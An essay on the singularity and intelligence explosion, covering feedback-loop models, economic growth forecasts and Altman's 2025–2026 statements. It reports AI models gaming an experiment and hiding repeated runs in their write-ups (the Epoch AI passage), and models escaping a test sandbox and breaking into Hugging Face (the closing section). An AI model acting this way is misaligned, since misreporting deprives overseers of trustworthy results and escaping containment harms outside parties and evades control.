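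Chalmers grouped the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles, such as shrinking gains, would stop the loop from working. Correlation obstacles would make the loop improve the wrong abilities, so that machines might get better at programming but no better at science or at making peace. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and he considered these the most serious, especially a lack of motivation. People might refuse to build AI+, or AI+ might see no advantage in creating its replacement. At the West Point military academy, he raised the possibility of a government ban, and the consensus was that the United States wouldn't impose one, for fear that another country would develop the technology first.

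Twenty-six commentaries followed. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity and seven that wholeheartedly rejected one. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument counts a machine as a new generation only if it exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount. That makes the argument valid, but it doesn't show that machines would keep improving by that much.

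Chalmers conceded that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who said that if people could train a "superteacher" who was better than anyone at training teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because the pupils' brains soon limit what better teaching can achieve. An advocate of Good's argument has to explain why machine design won't reach limits of its own.

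### When the loop speeds up

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step, not how long it takes. Later researchers have used a quantity that covers both, r, which is the number of times AI capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling its capability doubles the amount of research it does in a year. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI works twice as fast. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, keeps a steady pace if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1. Each doubling takes

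2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts every run with a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 96 months | 272 months | 768 months | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 20.2 months | 24.0 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
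| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 1.6 months | 2.5 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable by this measure. With r at 0.4, the feedback loop exists and AI does all the work, but hardly anyone would call the result an explosion.

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as described earlier, with a = 1 − 1/r. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years. Yudkowsky's halving series assumes that research never gets harder, which makes r infinite. In practice, r would fall as researchers used up the available ideas, so acceleration would eventually stop even if it started.

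*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 as the low, central and high estimates for AI software. The central estimate is just above the threshold, and the range allows results as different as 18,000 years and two and a half years. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that this debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. One difficulty is that the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would have brought alone.

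### The same loop at different speeds

A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. (Neutron numbers grew only exponentially, because uranium doesn't get better at splitting.)

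AI development has delays too. Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought distinguish three loops with different delays. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. The researchers expect AI to take over software first and factories last, with each loop adding to the earlier ones. They compare the three resulting types of explosion using "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power.

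| Type of explosion | Loops required | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 10¹² |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Producing a stock of new chips: many months | 75% | 10¹⁸ |
| Full stack | All three | Building chip factories: years | 90% | 10²³ |

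The researchers call these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. It is still plausible that the fastest loop is the least certain to accelerate, and that the loop in which robots build more robots is the most certain, though it would be the slowest to start. Doubling the number of robots doubles their output, so even a small improvement in robot design would push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to get.

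Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then its improvement slows until chips and factories catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops.

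Even the rapid scenario is slower than the hard takeoff of under 100 hours that Vinge considered in 2005. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff within days is very unlikely, because training a model takes months and the supply of computing power is limited. But they think effective compute could eventually double every day or so, compared with every three months recently. They set no minimum speed for an explosion, since any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. Someone who defines the singularity by this loop therefore still has to choose a threshold for when it has arrived.

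### How far the loop has closed

AI has taken over much of the programming in AI research. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that most people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley wrote all their code through AI systems, and increasingly had AI test and check it too.

The laboratories expect to go much further. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Anthropic believed its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that plans to use an automated research system to improve its own AI first. But people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Altman's remark in December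 about a button that nobody had pushed suggests that this had not fundamentally changed.

The work that people still do limits how fast research can go. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. A more capable AI could raise that limit only by taking over some of the last tenth. The runs in the table apply only once AI does all the research. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. This is a more useful way to follow progress than asking whether AI "does research".

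In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not believe that it would enable fully automated AI research and development (METR, 2026). METR had little confidence in its own measurements and relied partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI.

The most direct test so far is an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026). Owen and Bye asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and improve on the results.

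On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied methods it had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

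The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither fully matched its result. Fable 5 also fell short of that result when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

This is good evidence that the loop had not closed by the autumn of 2026, but it comes from one demanding task. The models had to match a published success, and journals don't publish the many ideas that human researchers try and abandon. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The misleading write-ups may be a more lasting problem, because if people have to check every result, they remain part of the loop however fast the AI works.

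Other evidence supports this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies from 2026 to contrast open-ended research with the narrow tasks on which agents now make progress, where success is easy to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This looks like a mild form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, since programming skill has advanced further than research judgment.

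It may not last. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, including rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. They also found that these abilities were getting harder to measure, so outsiders might not notice promptly if the loop closed.

### The loop and the two leading definitions

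An intelligence explosion could meet either leading definition of the singularity. In the rapid scenario, software alone might produce a superhuman mind within months, which would meet Vinge's definition. In the gradual scenario, AI, chips and factories would improve one another for years with no obvious moment of transition. This would meet the definition based on compounding change, even if superhuman minds appeared along the way.

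Either kind of singularity could happen without Good's loop. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. The machines eventually become smarter than people, even if people do all the design work. For compounding change, Yudkowsky points to Hanson's model of an economy staffed by computer simulations of human brains. That economy doubles in size within months, although the model includes no mind smarter than today's people.

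*Against the singularity hypothesis* helps explain why Good's loop can't settle the dispute between Vinge and von Neumann. It breaks a singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. The loop concerns the first two parts, but Vinge and von Neumann disagreed about the third. Even a precise value for r would not show which of them had picked the right turning point.

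## Growth curves that reach infinity: population and economic output

In a paper published in *Science* in November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That was nine days before Musk's "Welcome to the Singularity". Slightly more than 8.3 billion people were alive on that date, based on the January figure and growth rate in GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*.

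The three researchers also called their date a "singularity", in the mathematical sense. Their version of the idea has an advantage over most others because it concerns something people count.

### A curve fitted to two thousand years

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be an exception. People can talk to one another and so cooperate against hunger and disease, and a large population may do this better than a small one. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which makes growth hyperbolic. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

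N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles every time the number of years left halves.

The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%, and the researchers gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. They added that, with the data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called the equations "earnest and scholarly". Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks the researchers were joking, since they dated the end to a Friday the 13th.

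| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

On the day before doomsday, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every 2.2 square meters of land. The paper predicts that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

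For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the population itself. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it keeps rising. By Roodman's figures, the real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. The formula's rate overtook the real rate in the 1970s, about two decades before its predicted population overtook the real population.

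This changed because people began having fewer children. Women had about five each on average in the early 1960s and 2.3 by 2024. Roodman explains that through most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, whose standard of living hardly improved. In the last century or so, living standards rose instead, and people in most of the world had fewer children. A larger population could still produce more ideas, and the ideas still produced more wealth, but the wealth no longer made the population grow faster.

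*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources. No population can grow forever, but that is probably not why this forecast failed, because birth rates fell while food supplies per person were rising. A more serious problem, noted on the same page, is that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits the data reasonably well. The margin of five and a half years was therefore far too narrow. It included only the uncertainty in the date if the equation was right, and left out the chance that the equation would stop applying.

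Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed preventing runaway growth with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the average family to just over two children. Average family size has since come close to that level without a global controller, although some governments, notably China's, used coercion. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion.

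### Roodman's model of world output

If wealth no longer leads to population growth, economic output is the obvious thing to measure instead. Roodman did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, using estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. The first multiplies four million people by a subsistence income of $400 each, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 the figure was about $74 trillion, twice the level of 2000.

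A hyperbolic curve fits this history well too, but Roodman wanted a model that allowed for events such as the Black Death. He added random shocks to the equation, so each run produces a different history. In some runs, the economy takes off thousands of years earlier than in others. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs.

He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but it remained almost certain. For runs that start from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That chance is conditional on the model's basic structure being correct, as was the population formula's margin of error.

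Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each stage of history from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came in above the 90th percentile of its predictions, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. The four figures since 1990 were all low. This recent shortfall matters for the projected date, because his fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. That would take growth of about 11% a year from the 2019 level, compared with the world economy's usual rate of about 3%.

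The model fits the data well, and Roodman shows that it is also a special case of standard growth theory with one change: investment raises technology as well as the other inputs. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation invests four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

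Robert Solow's influential model from the 1950s avoids infinite output at a finite date by having technology improve at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Solow joked about the difference between saying that a quantity will eventually exceed any limit and saying that it will do so "before Christmas". But richer societies spend more on research, and once a model includes this, it is easy to explain accelerating growth and hard to explain steady growth.

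Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because the time new ideas take to spread is enough to rule it out. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in his model exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks AI is the most likely cause if growth takes off again. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median of 2047. He also says current conditions make it reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less.

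The population formula failed because greater wealth stopped leading to more births. AI could make up for the missing births, because a richer economy can build more computers and robots to do the work that additional people would have done. If AI remains a tool that needs a person to work with it, the number of people will continue to limit growth, and Roodman's curve will probably fail as von Foerster's did.

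### Two types of explosion and a weak link

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how much AI would have to automate for growth to explode. In what they call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, while in Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They class Kurzweil's forecast as Type I, which fits his double exponential. They think Vinge was predicting Type II, but this is doubtful because his definition never required an infinite quantity.

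A Type I explosion follows if machines take over every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output is then proportional to capital, and its growth rate is

g + sA − δ

where g is the rate at which technology improves, s the share of output that people invest, A the output from each unit of capital, and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Because A keeps rising, so does growth.

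This explosion can be so slow that people could live their whole lives during it and experience it as a long boom. If technology improves by 2% a year, people invest a quarter of output, a unit of capital initially yields 0.2 units of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, then output growth starts at 2% a year. It reaches 7% after 35 years, 17% after 70 and 37% after 105.

If machines also take over every task in research, the result can be Type II. New ideas make the economy richer, the economy builds more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if existing ideas make new ones easier to find, but this may not happen if ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that AI may be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond", meaning the ideas available to discover.

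Complete automation may not be necessary. In one version of their model, a Type II explosion can occur when machines do only half the tasks in production and research. That version assumes that doing more of one task can fairly easily make up for doing less of another. Philip Trammell found a mistake in the original proof and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones's annotated copy also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

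If tasks are harder to substitute, the slowest one limits total output. Suppose output depends equally on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of ½. If machines become infinitely productive at half of the tasks, output doubles, or quadruples if the displaced workers all move to the other half. Even infinite productivity at 90% of tasks would raise output only a hundredfold after the workers moved. Output would then stop growing unless productivity in the remaining tasks improved.

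Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion and colleagues caution that economic growth had not sped up by 2016, even though that year's fastest computer was about 10¹¹ times as fast as a code-breaking computer of 1943. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, with weak links slowing the acceleration.

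The history of computers is good evidence about machines that do a few tasks and leave the rest to people, but weaker evidence about machines that can learn any task. Coey adds in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at whichever tasks were holding back growth. Physical limits would remain, since nobody can build a power plant that violates the laws of thermodynamics. The dispute is therefore about whether any essential task will stay hard to improve after machines can do all the work, which past growth figures can't show.

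### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looks for early signs of explosive growth in American economic statistics. He starts from a simple model with two inputs, labor and "information capital", such as computers and software. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, or how readily businesses replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. If it is above 1, machines earn a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because machines can help produce more machines. If it is below 1, scarce labor limits growth.

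In an earlier draft, he defined the singularity as the time when growth exceeds 20% a year, a threshold that anyone can check. The draft contains one test of consumer spending and six of production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on products whose prices fall fastest | Prices and spending by industry | No, the share fell slightly |
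| Elasticity between capital and labor is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Unclear, since it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1890–2014 | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | 1948–2015 | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | From 1960 | No, the ratio slowly fell |
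| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Yes, but slowly |
| Statistics are hiding a boom, visible in industries that use computers | To 2014 | No |

According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, the published version tests whether capital goods are becoming much cheaper and whether wages are growing faster. The prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

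Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to estimate when they would matter. In his simulations, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. On the extended trend, the share would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus offers clear tests that anyone can repeat with new data, which most writers on the singularity do not. But his dates are weak because he extended the trends in straight lines, whereas under the hypothesis he was testing they would bend upward. In his own simulation, with information capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart. Tests in the early decades of that economy would have found little evidence of a singularity. People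 also did nearly all the research during the period his data cover, so the data can't show what happens when machines take it over.

Roodman's median date is 2047, and Nordhaus's extrapolations run to 2100 or later. Much of the difference comes from how far back each looked. Growth has generally accelerated over the last twelve thousand years, but in the American economy it has slowed over the last fifty. One participant in the online discussion suggested that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model ignores, and that allowing for this would delay his date by at least 20 to 40 years. That would bring it fairly close to Nordhaus's.

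### A doubling in four years before a doubling in one

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test to distinguish a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It would also double in eight years before it doubled in two.

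The word "slow" is misleading because doubling in four years requires growth of 18.9% a year, while the doubling before 2019 took 19 years. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and moderate if it lasts months or years.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argued that the disagreement is about what happens before powerful AI arrives. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anybody builds the better one. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still be extremely useful, so it would raise growth a great deal, though not to 100% a year.

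*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* tests this with a calculation. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
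| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output first doubles in a single year between years 4 and 5. It grows 1.98-fold over the four years before that, so this takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead of tripling, total output would grow 2.85-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would pass easily. Someone watching only the growth rate would have a few years' notice at best in either case. In the table, growth is still an ordinary 2% four years before it reaches 100%.

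### Growth in late 2026

Official growth figures are not close to any of these thresholds. Axios reported in November 2026 that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. At that rate it would double in 16 or 17 years. Some of the growth came from businesses building data centers for AI, which raises output whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive.

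Productivity growth looks less impressive and still doesn't pass Nordhaus's central test. In early 2026 the American Action Forum quoted an annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 and asked whether it would last. Growth had slowed by November 2026, when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, close to the average since the Second World War.

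The evidence on capital's share of income has moved further toward meeting Nordhaus's test. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of American national income, and that 2026 was likely to be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. Capital doesn't receive all of the rest, and its share is still far below the level at which growth takes off in his model.

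Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by the Richmond Fed, wrote in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from AI, given what current models are meant to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, AI adds 0.12 percentage points to annual world growth of about 2%. In another, based on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 18%.

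In September, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute published a model that converts assumptions about AI's abilities into growth rates up to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Even that rate is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, and it would double output in five years, slightly too slowly for Christiano's four-year doubling.

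### The Dallas Fed's singularity lines

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart showing the singularity as a possible path for American living standards. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plotted output per person from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 along four lines. Moneywise describes the historical line as remarkably steady, with growth of about 1.9% a year through two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of electricity and computers.

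One line continues this trend. In the central forecast, as Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, reports, AI raises growth to 2.1% for ten years. If growth then returned to its trend, Americans in 2050 would be about 2% richer than without AI. The other two lines begin with machines that surpass human intelligence and keep getting smarter. On one of them output shoots upward, and on the other humanity goes extinct and output falls to zero. (Strictly, output per person would be undefined, since there would be no people to divide by.)

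Richey objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither singularity line comes from a model or even a spreadsheet. That is fair if readers take the lines as forecasts, but they are more useful than he allows as a picture of the problem. The lines start from the same event and end at opposite extremes because the economy's path depends on the superhuman machines' goals, which no growth model includes.

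### Whether output would register the change

The extinction line raises the question of whether economic data would change early enough to warn of a singularity. Yudkowsky thinks they wouldn't. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his main expectation, which is steady growth of 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff because the four-year doubling never came, but someone would have to survive to apply the test.

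Output could also lag for less dramatic reasons. Businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology, and a laboratory may use its best system for its own research before selling access to it. People might therefore lose the chance to influence what happens before growth accelerates. Economists also measure output at the prices people pay, so a service that becomes nearly free can improve people's lives while adding almost nothing to the total. Altman has said that output may even fall.

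Christiano would reply that a technology powerful enough to take control of events is powerful enough to make a lot of money first, and that competing companies won't pass up that money. The events of 2026 partly support each side. AI companies' sales have grown very quickly, as his argument implies. But AI's abilities have so far grown much faster than economic output. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in a year when American productivity grew at its ordinary pace.

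Growth of 20% or 30% a year would be strong evidence of compounding change, and recognizing it would require no particular theory of the mind. But it would not show that Vinge's singularity had arrived. Factories full of robots that engineers fully understood could produce the same growth, as could Hanson's economy of simulated human brains. National accounts record what an economy produces and what people pay for it, not whether anyone can still follow the reasoning behind the decisions.

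## Sam Altman's gradual singularity, 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that humanity had already passed the event horizon. In July 2026 he said we were "in the singularity", although there was no sign of one in that year's national accounts, and in December he said we were on the eve of it. The black-hole metaphor can reconcile the 2025 and December statements, because an object crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity. But people who are already in the singularity can't also be waiting for it to begin, so Altman must have been using the word in at least two senses.

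### The merge

Altman avoided the word "singularity" in *The Merge* (2017). He suggested that people had stopped using it partly because it "implies a single moment in time", whereas the merging of humans and machines looked like a gradual process. He believed the merge was already a few years old, because phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and no single person understood the algorithms any longer. He also described a loop in which people build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips. He thought this "probably cannot be stopped", but ended by asking for worldwide coordination.

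Hudson (2017) replied within days that Altman's merge was different from the traditional singularity. In the traditional version, as he understood it, machine intelligence at some point improves so fast that "it becomes pointless to predict the future". In Altman's merge, human intelligence speeds up too, which assumes that the machines would want to bring people along. Hudson was right that the two ideas differ, but Altman didn't take the merge for granted. He thought people might instead serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

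The bigger problem with the merge is that so little counts as the start of one. Television and the printing press also changed how people felt and what they thought. If a technology only has to influence people in ways they don't fully understand, the merge could have begun centuries ago.

### A singularity that feels ordinary

By June 2025 Altman had gone back to the older word, "singularity", but no longer used it to mean a single moment. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, yet life was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People still died of disease, and robots were not walking the streets. He thought life felt normal because people quickly get used to new things. He wrote that "this is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes." For example, someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful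 paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel.

He named several loops that would keep the process going:

- AI helps researchers build better AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since the AI was not yet rewriting its own code unaided.
- AI earns money, which pays for more data centers, which run more AI.
- Robots build other robots, along with chip factories and data centers. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mining to trucking to manufacturing.

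These resemble the loops in software, chips and factories that Davidson and colleagues had described, with capital added. Altman considered what would happen if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, which would make research 10 or 120 times as fast. His singularity is gentle in how it feels to the people living through it, not in its speed, and he expected it to feel "impressive but manageable".

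Altman supported this by appealing to exponential growth, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But an exponential curve looks this way from every point, so it has no distinct point that could serve as an event horizon. The essay's opening claim needs another basis, and Altman supplied one when he wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He thought the hardest scientific insights had already come, and that existing tools and money would accomplish much of the remaining work. On this reading, the event horizon is a point of no return in a project. That is a judgment about people and their incentives, which a growth curve can't confirm.

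The essay also makes checkable forecasts. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described the mathematical world as in disarray afterward. Altman's next forecast, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do real-world tasks, is so hedged that it could hardly fail.

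### Mowshowitz's reply

Fortune (2025) placed Altman in the slow-takeoff camp, or at least the "slowish" one, and reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, took Altman's essay more seriously and disliked it more. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accepted for the sake of argument that the takeoff had started, and called the present "the calm before the storm". He argued that the world would become strange only once a superintelligence was built, so an uneventful 2025 was no evidence that the 2030s would be manageable.

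Mowshowitz is right about this. Altman's own picture of the curve supports him, because the past looks flat even to people about to see enormous changes.

He also attacked the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. People can't adapt to changes that kill them or take away the resources they need to live, and no amount of adapting would let them compete with something far more capable than they are. Altman had offered the reassurance that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought this was a very low bar that amounted to predicting people would be alive, since people did both in 10,000 BCE.

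On the merge, Mowshowitz pointed to chess, where humans working with computers could briefly beat computers playing alone, until the humans stopped adding anything. He thought medical diagnosis was going the same way. The chess example is a good reason to doubt that partnership will last, though chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal. In other areas, people who can't improve a machine's decisions might still help choose its goals, provided that machines keep taking instructions.

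Mowshowitz's main complaint was about that proviso. Altman's plan was to solve the alignment problem, making AI reliably pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz objected that the plan doesn't explain how to do the hard part. He also asked how all these AI systems could serve what people collectively want while giving each user a great deal of freedom.

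In 2025, Altman presented alignment followed by wide access as perhaps the best path, but by November 2026 he no longer thought that alignment would be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as writing that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

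### July 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in

Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He had been waiting for this his whole life and thought it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he also called some of other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

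Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for material to help them complete the test. None of the remarks that ABC News quoted from the podcast concern the break-in, although news reports covered the podcast and the break-in together.

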